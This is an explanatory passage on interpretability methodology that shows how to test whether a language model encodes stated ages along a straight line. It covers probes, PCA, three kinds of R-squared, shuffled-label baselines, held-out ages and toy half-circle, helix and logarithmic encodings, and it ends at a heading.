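# Testing whether a language model encodes age on a straight line: R-squared, projected activations and linear number representations

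## How language models turn numbers into vectors, and how researchers read them back

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those lists encode. A model may encode a quantity such as a person's age on a straight line, so that each extra year shifts the list by the same amount in the same direction. Researchers test for this by collecting the lists for many ages, reducing each to a position along one or a few directions, and measuring how well a straight line fits. The usual measure is R-squared, which equals 1 when the fit is perfect.

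Before fitting a line, the researcher has to decide which internal state to use, which word to read it at, and what counts as "age".

### From a sentence to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which handle text as a row of vectors. A vector is a list of numbers of fixed length, between 4,096 and 8,192 in the Llama 2 models that *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) examined. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut "They are 42 years old." into six tokens (They, are, 42, years, old and the full stop). The model then looks up each token in a table to get its vector, called the token's embedding. At this stage, 42 has the same embedding whether it is an age, a house number or a temperature.

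The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the vector at "42" can pick up something from "They are". It works in one direction only: in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, attention at position i sums over positions up to i and none after it. The second part, a feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. If h₀ is the embedding, the vector after the first layer is

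h₁ = h₀ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output),

and so on up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. On their account the stream does no processing itself. Layers take information from it and add information to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Below, "activation" means the vector in the residual stream for one token at one layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 6 × 32 = 192 activations for the six-token example sentence, not counting the embeddings, so a researcher who wants an activation for age 42 must choose one of them.

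After the last layer L, the model turns the final vector, h_L, into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as p = softmax(W · LN(h_L)). LN rescales the vector, the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. At the position of "42", these are probabilities for the next token, and "years" should have a fairly high one.

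Age can help a language model predict whether a text will go on to mention a pension or a school run, even though the model doesn't need it to predict "years" after "42". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that training tends to produce an internal distinction when it helps to predict later tokens, and not otherwise. This is a reason to expect the model to encode age in some form, but not necessarily along a straight line.

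### One token or several

The division above kept 42 whole, but many tokenizers do not. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, list three open models that do. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, Pythia-6.9B for those up to 557, and GPT-J for those up to 361. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models split numbers into digits, so that 42 becomes 4 followed by 2, according to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Older tokenizers could be inconsistent. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that GPT-3's had single tokens for only some three-digit numbers. In their example, 710 has its own token but 711 does not. In GPT-2, 819 of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999 are single tokens, according to *Convergent Evolution* (2026).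 Tokenizers also differ in how they treat the space before a number. Two Claude models seem to group digits in threes and give the preceding space its own token, judging by token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026).

How a tokenizer splits numbers matters because attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a model that splits 42 into digits, the activation at "4" is the same vector in "They are 42", "They are 47" and "They are 4", so no analysis can recover the age from it. The earliest usable position is the last digit. Even there, the vector starts as the embedding of "2" and the tens digit has to arrive through attention, so an early layer of this model is a poor match for the same layer of a model that treats 42 as a single token.

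Many researchers read activations at the end of the phrase or later. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of each place name or title. For news headlines, they also tried adding a full stop and reading there, which noticeably improved their prediction of publication dates. They suggest that full stops hold some summary of the sentence before them. A later token also helps when testing for age, because the full stop in "They are 42 years old." is the same token for every age. Any difference between the activations there must have come from earlier in the sentence. At the number itself, part of the difference is just the difference between two entries in the embedding table.

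The range of ages also needs some care because numbers with more digits can take more tokens. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) notes that between 9 and 10, Gemma and Qwen go from one token to two, while Mistral and Phi go from two to three because their counts include the leading space. The count rises again at 100. In these models, prompts covering ages 5 to 100 therefore change length twice for reasons unrelated to aging.

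### Directions, projections and probes

If a model's activations had only two numbers each, every activation would be a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the sheet would be the activation space. A real activation space has thousands of axes, but the same ideas apply.

Suppose the activations for prompts about 20-year-olds centre on the point (1.6, 1.2), those for 40-year-olds on (3.2, 2.4), and those for 60-year-olds on (4.8, 3.6). These points lie on one line, along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is a vector of length one. Projecting an activation (x, y) onto that direction gives 0.8x + 0.6y. For the three points, this is 2, 4 and 6, or age divided by ten. Age is spread across both axes here, and there is little reason to expect a real model to keep it on a single axis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would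 not change the model's behaviour.

Activations for individual prompts scatter around these centres. One sentence about a 40-year-old might land at (2.6, 3.2) because it is formal, and another at (3.8, 1.6) because it is chatty. Both project to 4 because the difference in tone is at right angles to the age direction. Their average is (3.2, 2.4), the centroid for age 40. Cacioli computed centroids this way, averaging each number's activations over four carrier sentences. Averaging removes much of the variation due to wording, but it also hides how widely the individual prompts scatter.

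In practice the age direction is unknown, and researchers commonly look for it in two ways. The first, a linear probe, uses examples labelled with the age. It predicts age as w · h + b, where h is the activation, and a fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the errors small. In the toy case, w = (8, 6) and b = 0 work: the formal sentence gives 8 × 2.6 + 6 × 3.2 = 40. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples, so Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored their probes on examples not used in the fitting.

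Principal component analysis, or PCA, uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If age shows up among the first few components, it accounts for much of the variance in the activations. But something else may account for more. If formal and chatty sentences in the toy example sit five units either side of the age line, the variance due to tone is 25, against about 2.7 for the three ages, so the first component follows tone. If PCA is run on the centroids instead, with equal numbers of formal and chatty sentences at each age, the differences in tone cancel and the first component follows age. The results therefore depend quite heavily on which prompts the researchers use and whether they average the activations first.

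### The linear representation hypothesis

All this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and that position along that direction gives the concept's strength or value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of its appeal to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented the change of gender. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one set of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

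Lee and colleagues found the phrase in a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people hold numerical samples along an imaginary number line, which is fairly close to what the age test checks for. The machine-learning version took off after a 2022 Anthropic paper on how networks pack many features into few dimensions. It has a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). Because a single counterexample would refute the strong form and hardly anything could refute the weak one, Lee and colleagues want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that "Llama 3.1 8B encodes stated ages from 20 to 80 linearly at layer 19, over these prompts."

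*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that the model stores features linearly, as a sum of directions, and that a linear function can recover them. A probe tests the second claim directly but is weaker evidence for the first, because a linear function can sometimes accurately recover a quantity that the model stores along a curve.

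A continuous quantity is a harder test of linear representation than a yes-or-no concept, because any two points lie on a line. If a concept has only two values, such as "true" and "false", their centroids always define a direction, and the remaining question is whether the groups overlap. Ages from 20 to 80 give 61 centroids. To represent age on a line, these centroids must lie along one direction in order of age, and they must also be evenly spaced if each year is to be an equal step. Gurnee and Tegmark noted in 2023 that the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis was almost always for binary or categorical features.

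Position along a direction can also mean different things. Beckmann and Queloz write that a larger projection can mean more of a gradable property such as weight, but that for entities and all-or-nothing properties it means something like how strongly the text brings them to mind. Age could behave either way, so a large projection might come from an old person or from a passage that dwells on age.

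### Lines, arcs, circles and helices

If the activations for different ages do not fall on a line, they may still fall on a feature manifold, which is the usual name for the low-dimensional curve or surface that activations trace as one concept varies. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. This section uses the word informally.

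Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain what shape a concept's activations should form. If nearby values of the concept get nearby activations and different values get different activations, the shape must connect the values in the same way the concept does. Age runs from low to high without repeating, so its activations should trace a curve with two ends. Days of the week repeat, so their activations should trace a closed loop.

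This leaves plenty of freedom. A curve with two ends may be a straight line, in which case the hypothesis holds in its simplest form. It may be an arc, like part of a rainbow, where the ages stay in order but the direction from 20 to 30 differs from the direction from 70 to 80. The plain example of a loop is a circle. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, combines the two: it advances along an axis while going round. Its simplest form for whole numbers is

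n → (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

The first coordinate of the helix grows steadily with n, and the other two trace a circle once every ten steps, so 32, 42 and 52 share a position on the circle and differ only along the axis. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a version with several circles of different periods to the numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher who projects a helix onto its axis alone will see a straight line and miss the circular part.

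### Three things called age

Papers in this area use "age" for at least three different quantities, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

The simplest case is an age stated in the text, as in "They are 42 years old." Here the number is part of the text that the tokenizer splits into tokens. A probe may respond to the numeral rather than the age. One check is to run the probe on "They are 42 miles away."

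A chatbot may also estimate its user's age when the user hasn't given it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for this in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models write 4,000 conversations with imagined users, appended a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activation at its last token. The best validation accuracy was 0.98. But the probes sorted users into four brackets (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 64, and over 64), so users aged 20 and 60 counted as the same, and the score doesn't show whether age lies on a line. It may not show much about the model's inferences either, since the wording of a conversation can reveal the user's age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked four well-known probing claims, including the claim that models represent their users'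 demographics, against a floor, which is the score achievable from the input text alone, without the model's activations. Some claims held up, while the text largely explained others.

A text may also imply an age through a birth year. Someone born in 1984 turns 42 in 2026, but the string "42" appears nowhere in the text, and a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits the birth year into 198 and 4. To arrive at the age, the model has to combine the birth year with a date for the present. If every prompt assumes the same present year, age is a linear function of birth year, so a linear probe can predict age from activations that encode only the birth year, with its constant term supplying the present year. Prompts therefore have to vary the present year as well to test whether the model encodes age itself. For instance, one could include a character born in 1952 in a story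 set in 1994, who also turns 42.

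## The R-squared test, worked through for age

An age stated in the text is the easiest kind to test because the researcher writes it into the prompt and so knows the right answer. Bhalla and colleagues ran 99 prompts of the form "They are {age} years old." through Llama 3.1 8B and kept the last token's activation at layer 19. The worked example below uses the same setup for ages 1 to 99.

### From 99 prompts to one score

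Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the researcher starts with a table of 99 rows and 4,096 columns. Llama 3.1 has a single token for each of these ages, so the full stop comes at the same position in every prompt. The prompt "They are 1 years old." is ungrammatical, which could push its activation away from the others, so it is worth running the test with and without that prompt.

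The next step is to centre the activations by subtracting their average, h̄, from each of them. All 99 come from nearly the same sentence, so they have a large part in common, and without centring a search for the main direction would mostly find that common part. The researcher then picks a direction v of length one, such as the first principal component, and projects each activation onto it:

zᵢ = v · (hᵢ − h̄).

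Now each prompt has a true age yᵢ and a single coordinate zᵢ, and the researcher can fit a line, ŷᵢ = a + b·zᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the predicted age. Least squares chooses a and b to make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², as small as possible. Because the coordinates average zero after centring, the solution is short: a is the mean age ȳ, and b = Σzᵢyᵢ / Σzᵢ². The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

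The bottom of the fraction is the total squared error from guessing the mean age every time. For ages 1 to 99, the mean is 50 and this total is 80,850. R-squared is the share of this error that the line removes. As Modell (2026) explains in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. A least-squares line can score below 0 on new data, but not on the data used to fit it, because setting b to zero and guessing the mean would already score 0.

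The score should therefore come from ages left out of the fit. With only 99 ages, the usual method is cross-validation. The researcher splits the ages into, say, ten groups, fits on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats with each group in turn until every age has a prediction. Leave-one-out cross-validation does this one age at a time. The researcher then computes R-squared once, from all 99 held-out predictions. A single held-out age has no variance, so it can't have an R-squared of its own. The average activation and the principal components should also come from the training ages alone.

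Researchers often repeat the test at every layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. Picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the scores makes the result look somewhat better than it is, so they should also choose the layer using the training ages.

### Three scores under one name

From the same activations, a researcher can compute at least three scores and call each of them R-squared.

First-component R-squared is the score just described, with v set to the first principal component. It measures whether the direction in which the activations vary most also represents age in equal steps. Because PCA doesn't use the ages, the risk of overfitting is small.

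Decoding R-squared uses a direction w fitted to predict age from the activations. The predicted age is ŷᵢ = ȳ + w · (hᵢ − h̄), where w has a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in hᵢ, and the score is the share of the variance in age that the prediction accounts for. A high score on held-out ages means that some linear function of the activations recovers age, but the direction may account for almost none of the variation among the activations.

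Encoding R-squared runs the regression the other way, predicting the activation from the age: ĥᵢ = h̄ + (yᵢ − ȳ)·u. Least squares gives u = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(hᵢ − h̄) / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², which is the average change in the activation per year of age. The score is

R²(encoding) = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. This is the share of all the variation among the activations that a straight, evenly spaced age line accounts for. It reaches 1 only if every activation lies exactly on such a line.

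The toy example from the previous section distinguishes the three. Its ages 20, 40 and 60 lie along one direction, with a variance of about 2.7. Formal or chatty wording moves the activations at right angles to that direction, with a variance of 25. One formal and one chatty sentence for each age give six activations, which a researcher can analyse separately or average by age.

| Score | Six separate activations | Three averages, one per age |
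|---|---|---|
| First-component R-squared | 0 | 1 |
| Decoding R-squared | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding R-squared | 0.10 | 1 |

So the same model and sentences can give scores of 0, 0.10 and 1. A paper that reports an R-squared for age needs to state which regression it ran and whether it averaged the activations first. More varied wording would lower the encoding score further, even if the model encoded age in the same way. With a single template the wording is constant, so anything that keeps the encoding score below 1 must come from the numbers, such as a bend in the line or a difference between odd and even ages.

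Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, uses both regressions. It first finds functions of a concept, such as release date, that a linear function of the activations predicts well. It then regresses the activations on those functions to find the directions that encode them. The scores Modell reports come from the first step, so they are decoding scores. The decoding weights w and the encoding direction u can point in different directions, because w also has to cancel out anything else that varies along u.

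Instead of using one component or all 4,096 numbers, we can fit age on the k largest principal components. Gurnee and Tegmark did this for places and dates and also tracked the Spearman correlation, which depends only on whether the predictions come in the right order. It rose much faster with k than R-squared did. The two measures can differ a lot. If a model placed ages along one direction by their logarithm, so that the step from 1 to 2 was as large as the step from 40 to 80, the order would be perfect and the Spearman correlation would be 1, but the R-squared of a straight line through ages 1 to 99 would be about 0.80.

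### Fitting shuffled ages

Decoding R-squared is the score most prone to overfitting. A probe on the full activation has 4,096 weights and only 99 ages to match. Once centred, 99 activations normally span 98 dimensions, which is enough to reproduce any list of 99 ages exactly. An unregularized probe would then get an in-sample R-squared of 1 even if the researcher shuffled the ages, so that the prompt about a 42-year-old carried the label 7.

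Cutting the activations down to a few principal components helps less than one might expect. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reduced their age activations to 64 dimensions before averaging them by age. They went on to fit curves rather than to score a line, but 64 makes a useful example. With p components and n points, the expected in-sample R-squared on shuffled labels is

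p / (n − 1).

With 64 components and 99 ages, regressing shuffled ages on the components gives an expected R-squared of 64/98, or about 0.65. Ten components would give 0.10 and a single component 0.01. The 99 centred ages form a vector in a 98-dimensional space, and shuffling them points that vector in an arbitrary direction. R-squared is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in the p dimensions spanned by the components, which is p/98 on average. Encoding R-squared has only one predictor, age, so its expected value on shuffled ages is 1/98 however many numbers the activation has.

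R-squared for individual shuffles varies around this average. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the full distribution for labels that are pure normal noise. In this report's notation, it is a Beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (n − 1 − p)/2. With 64 components its standard deviation is about 0.07, so meaningless labels would routinely score from 0.52 to 0.78. The ages 1 to 99 are not normal noise, but *Connecting model-based and model-free approaches to linear least squares regression* (2018) derives the same distribution without any assumption about the labels, by treating the predictors as the noise.

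Whether a score of 0.6 is high therefore depends on how many data points the fit used relative to the number of activation components. With 64 components and 99 ages, 0.6 is slightly worse than chance. An informal write-up, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, describes least-squares fits above 0.6 on a small Llama model as "decent", which is fair if the fits used far more tokens than the activations have dimensions.

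Adjusted R-squared corrects for the average inflation:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1).

Adjusted R-squared lowers the average score for shuffled ages from 0.65 to 0, but it also spreads the scores out. With 64 components, their standard deviation would be about 0.19, so testing the fit on held-out data is a better remedy for overfitting.

Ridge regression is the standard way to fit a probe with more weights than examples. It adds a penalty on large weights and minimises Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². If X is the table of centred activations and y the list of centred ages, the solution is

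w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With λ = 0 the inverse does not exist here, because infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Any positive λ gives a single solution, but it no longer fits the ages exactly. The penalty multiplies the weight on each principal component by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the squared coordinates along that component. This shrinks the weights most in directions where the activations barely vary, so the fit depends mainly on directions where they vary a lot. That makes memorising harder but not impossible, and with a small λ the in-sample score on shuffled ages is still close to 1.

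Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within their training data. For least squares, a single fit is enough to compute every leave-one-out error. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that the error for a left-out point equals its in-sample error divided by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where the leverage hᵢᵢ measures how strongly the point influences its own prediction. The average leverage is the number of fitted coefficients divided by the number of points. With 64 components and a constant fitted to 99 points, it is 65/99, so a typical held-out error is nearly three times the in-sample one, or about six years if the in-sample error is two.

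More data would help too. Modell suggests that the largest models might need tens of thousands of examples, and recommends reducing the dimensions by PCA first when the dataset is smaller. But there are only about a hundred ages, and ten sentences about each give 990 activations, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The ten sentences about 42-year-olds also share a label, so they add less information than ten new ages would.

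### The same error on a wider range of ages

Even a properly held-out R-squared depends on which ages the researcher tests. R-squared is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the ages, and a wider range of ages has a larger variance. Across ages 1 to 99 the variance is about 817, so a probe with a root-mean-square error of five years scores 1 − 25/817, or 0.97. Across ages 20 to 40 the variance is about 37, so an equally accurate probe scores 1 − 25/37, or 0.32.

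Researchers who estimate people's ages from brain scans have run into the same problem. *Mind the gap*, a study of their performance measures, finds that a low R-squared on a test set with a narrow age range does not necessarily mean the model is poor, and that R-squared falls when the average age differs between the training and test sets. Suppose a probe predicts every age exactly ten years too high. Its R-squared is 0.88 on ages 1 to 99 and −1.7 on ages 20 to 40. The squared correlation between predicted and true ages, which some papers also call R-squared, is 1 on both ranges because it ignores a constant shift.

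Over a wide range of ages, a probe can also score highly with only coarse information. A probe that could only tell whether someone was under 50, and predicted the average age of that half, would score 0.75 on ages 1 to 99. One that recovered only the tens digit, and predicted about 45 for everyone in their forties, would score 0.99. A probe can therefore score this high even if the model does not distinguish 42 from 47. Ages spread around a half circle can also score highly, so a high score doesn't establish that they lie on a straight line.

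### Holding out ages, templates and ranges

The 99-prompt design has one sentence per age, so holding out a prompt also holds out its age. With several templates, a random split might put the same age in both sets, such as "They are 42 years old." in the training set and "She turned 42 last week." in the test set. A probe could then do well by memorizing the age for each numeral in the training set.

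Gurnee and Tegmark describe this problem for maps. If a model had a separate, nearly perpendicular direction for each country, a probe could predict latitude by adding up those directions, each weighted by its country's latitude. The model would encode only which country a place is in, and the latitudes would come from the probe's weights. The same could happen with ages. Suppose a model gave each of the 99 numerals its own direction, all at right angles and in no order. A probe that weighted each direction by its age would score 1 on new sentences about ages in its training data. For an age missing from that data, it would have no weight and would predict the mean of the training ages. If each age were tested with a probe trained on the other 98, the score would be −0.02.

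Holding out whole ages therefore distinguishes an ordered encoding from a lookup table. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) had to hold out whole numbers in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* because they probed the embedding table, which has only one vector per number. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested a probe on each group after training it on the others. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same principle to letter counting by using different words for training and testing, so memorising each word's count does not help.

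The test should also hold out whole templates, because a direction that works for "They are 42 years old." might depend on that sentence. With ten templates and 99 ages, a researcher could set aside two templates and 20 randomly chosen ages. The probe would train on 632 prompts and be tested on the 40 that combine a held-out age with a held-out template. The other 318 prompts would be left out of both sets because each shares either an age or a template with the training data. Even then, results on templates may not carry over to ordinary text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes for the logarithm of a number scored above 0.998 on a synthetic dataset and 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers.

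Randomly chosen test ages still have close neighbours in the training set, so predicting 42 may only require interpolating between 41 and 43. A harder test is to extrapolate, for example by training on ages 1 to 79 and testing on 80 to 99. If the ages lie on a straight line with equal steps, the fit should carry over, whereas on a curve the errors should grow with age. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) found that probes of older word embeddings, trained on a random 80% of the integers from −500 to 500, decoded the remaining integers accurately but did poorly on numbers outside the training range. Failure to extrapolate is not conclusive, since the probe may be the cause, particularly if it is nonlinear. The short test range also lowers R-squared, so a five-year error on ages 80 to 99 gives only 0.25.

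### Shuffled ages, control tasks and untrained models

The formula p/(n − 1) gives the chance level for a plain least-squares fit. For ridge regression or any procedure with several steps, shuffling the ages and rerunning everything a few hundred times is a simpler way to estimate the chance level.

When the prompts use several templates, the baseline depends on how the researcher shuffles the ages. If every prompt gets its own random label, the ten sentences about 42-year-olds receive ten different ages. No lookup table could fit them, so the baseline will be misleadingly low. If all ten sentences receive the same wrong age, a lookup table fits the shuffled ages as well as the real ones, and the baseline shows how much of the score memorisation could produce.

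This second kind of shuffle is similar to the control task in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could get these tags right only by memorising the words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions cut its control accuracy to 64.0% and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is an argument for probing ages through a few principal components.

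Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer. Age probes could have the same problem, since early layers at the number's own position still hold much of the numeral's embedding. The more decodable representation is also not always the more useful one. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared models that turn whole passages into single vectors. Numbers were easier to decode from the older encoder-based models, but models built on large language models did better at a retrieval task that depended on numbers.

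Later work disputes what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, and that random tags make the task artificial and quite unlike language. If control accuracy reflected only the probe's capacity to memorise, it should not depend on which model the activations come from, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when they came from a model with random weights. Low selectivity for age could therefore come from an overly flexible probe, or from a model that encodes each numeral very distinctly and also encodes its value. Holding out whole ages from training addresses the problem more directly. A control task adds nothing in that case, because no probe can predict a random label for an age missing from its training data.

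A model with random weights is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing about age, so any score it gets must come from the text, the tokenizer and the probe. If each age is a single token, its embedding in such a model is a random vector, and held-out ages should score about 0. Kadlčík and colleagues ran a similar check, and their probes decoded no numbers correctly from random vectors or a shuffled embedding table.

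If a model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a linear probe could in principle predict held-out ages even when the model is untrained. At the "2" of 42, the untrained model has a vector for the 2, and attention adds something that depends on the 4. A two-digit age is ten times the first digit plus the second, so a probe trained on ages that include every digit could combine these to predict ages it wasn't trained on. With such a tokenizer, a good score on held-out ages is weak evidence that the model has learned to encode age, unless the untrained model fails the same test.

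The linear probe can also be compared with a more flexible one, such as a small neural network. If the network predicts held-out ages much better, the activations contain information about age that is not in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark made this comparison for places and dates, using networks with 256 neurons, and found little improvement. The comparison is weaker with 99 ages, because the network may do badly only for lack of data.

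### Reporting the error in years

Reporting the error in years avoids some of the problems with R-squared, and studies that estimate age from brain scans routinely report it. For example, *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* gives R-squared, the mean and median absolute error, and the share of people whose predicted age was within one or two years of their actual age.

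Errors in years also depend on the age range, as *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation* points out for the mean absolute error. Guessing 50 for every age from 1 to 99 gives an average error of 24.7 years, while guessing 30 for every age from 20 to 40 gives 5.2. A probe with a mean error of five years would be excellent over the first range but hardly better than guessing over the second, so its error is best reported alongside the guessing error.

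The share of exactly correct ages is an even stricter measure. A probe whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years has an R-squared of 0.97 on ages 1 to 99, but its rounded output is correct only about 8% of the time. Kadlčík and colleagues scored their probes by exact accuracy, and noted that an earlier probe had low accuracy even though its outputs correlated with the numbers.

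With so few ages, any of these figures also needs a margin of error. The brain-scan study randomly resampled its participants 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recorded how much the scores varied. For a language model, the resampling should draw ages rather than single prompts and keep all the prompts for each age together, because the errors on ten sentences about 42-year-olds will tend to go in the same direction.

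## What a high R-squared leaves open

Suppose a linear probe scores 0.98 on held-out ages and templates, while shuffled ages and an untrained model both score about zero. This would be good evidence that a linear function can recover age from the activations. It would be weaker evidence that the model "encodes age on a straight line", because that phrase combines five claims:

- Some function of the activation, however complicated, gives the age.
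- A linear function of the activation gives the age.
- The centroids for successive ages lie along a one-dimensional curve.
- The curve is straight.
- Equal steps in age are equal distances along the curve.

A linear function is a function and a straight line is a curve, but otherwise one of these claims can fairly easily be true without another. If a model placed ages 1 to 99 around a full circle, with 99 next to 1, the angle would give the age exactly, but the best linear function of the two coordinates would have an R-squared of only 6/π², or 0.61. Age can also be linearly decodable when the activations don't lie on a curve. A model could give every numeral a large component in its own direction and add a small component, proportional to age, in a shared direction. A linear function that picked out the small component would recover the age, yet the activation for 42 would be hardly any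 closer to the one for 43 than to the one for 80.

One can join any 99 points in order of age to make a curve, so the claim about a curve is meaningful only if a smooth curve through the points for some ages also passes close to the points for the others.

Two of the three scores from the previous section, decoding R-squared and first-component R-squared, are relevant only to the two claims about recovering age. The third, encoding R-squared, supports all five claims when it is computed on centroids and is close to 1.

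### A half circle, a helix and a logarithmic scale

Three made-up encodings show how far the scores can diverge from the geometry. In the first, ages lie evenly along a half circle. Let the angle t run from −π/2 at age 1 to π/2 at age 99, and let each activation be (cos t, sin t). The variance is 1/2 along the sin t axis and about 0.09 along the other, so sin t is the first principal component. With many evenly spaced ages, the covariance of t and sin t is 2/π and the variance of t is π²/12. The R-squared of a straight-line fit is therefore

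R² = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

The exact figure for 99 ages is 0.985. The other coordinate, cos t, is the same for ages equally far above and below 50, so it doesn't help a linear probe, and the decoding R-squared is the same. Yet the direction from one age to the next turns through 180 degrees between the youngest and the oldest.

The errors are more informative than the R-squared. The typical error is only 3.5 years, but the fitted line puts 1-year-olds at about 10, 71-year-olds at 75 and 99-year-olds at 90. A plot of error against age would make this pattern obvious.

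Another check is to add age squared as a second predictor in the encoding regression. This raises encoding R-squared from 0.83 to 0.99 for the half circle, but would not raise it for an evenly spaced straight line. The curve bends if the direction of the extra term is at right angles to the age direction. If the two directions are parallel, the line is straight but the ages are unevenly spaced along it.

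The second encoding is a helix, the shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numerals, here with a single circle. It places age n at

(0.1n, 5 cos(2πn/10), 5 sin(2πn/10)).

Age is ten times the first coordinate, so decoding R-squared is exactly 1. But the variance along that coordinate is only 8.2, compared with 25 for the circle, and encoding R-squared is about 0.25. The first two principal components mostly follow the circle. R-squared is 0.04 for the first component, and age only appears clearly on the third, where R-squared is 0.96.

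On this helix, the activation for 42 is slightly closer to the one for 72 (3.0 units away) than to the one for 43 (3.09 units away). A high first-component R-squared doesn't rule out a helix. Reducing the radius from 5 to 2.5 raises first-component R-squared from 0.04 to above 0.99, although the circle still accounts for 43% of the variance.

The third encoding is a straight line on which position is the logarithm of age. As the previous section noted, the R-squared for ages 1 to 99 is about 0.80. In the continuous limit, where age x runs evenly from 0 to 1, the covariance of x and ln x is 1/4, and their variances are 1/12 and 1, so

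R² = (1/4)² / (1/12 × 1) = 0.75.

A perfectly straight line can therefore have a much lower R-squared than a half circle. Logarithmic spacing is much harder to detect over a narrower range of ages. For ages 20 to 80, it gives an R-squared of 0.97, even though the step from 20 to 21 is nearly four times as long as the step from 79 to 80.

| | Half circle | Helix, radius 5 | Logarithmic line |
|---|---|---|---|
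| Straight | No | No | Yes |
| Equal steps along the curve | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-component R-squared | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Decoding R-squared | 0.99 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Encoding R-squared | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

### The horseshoe effect

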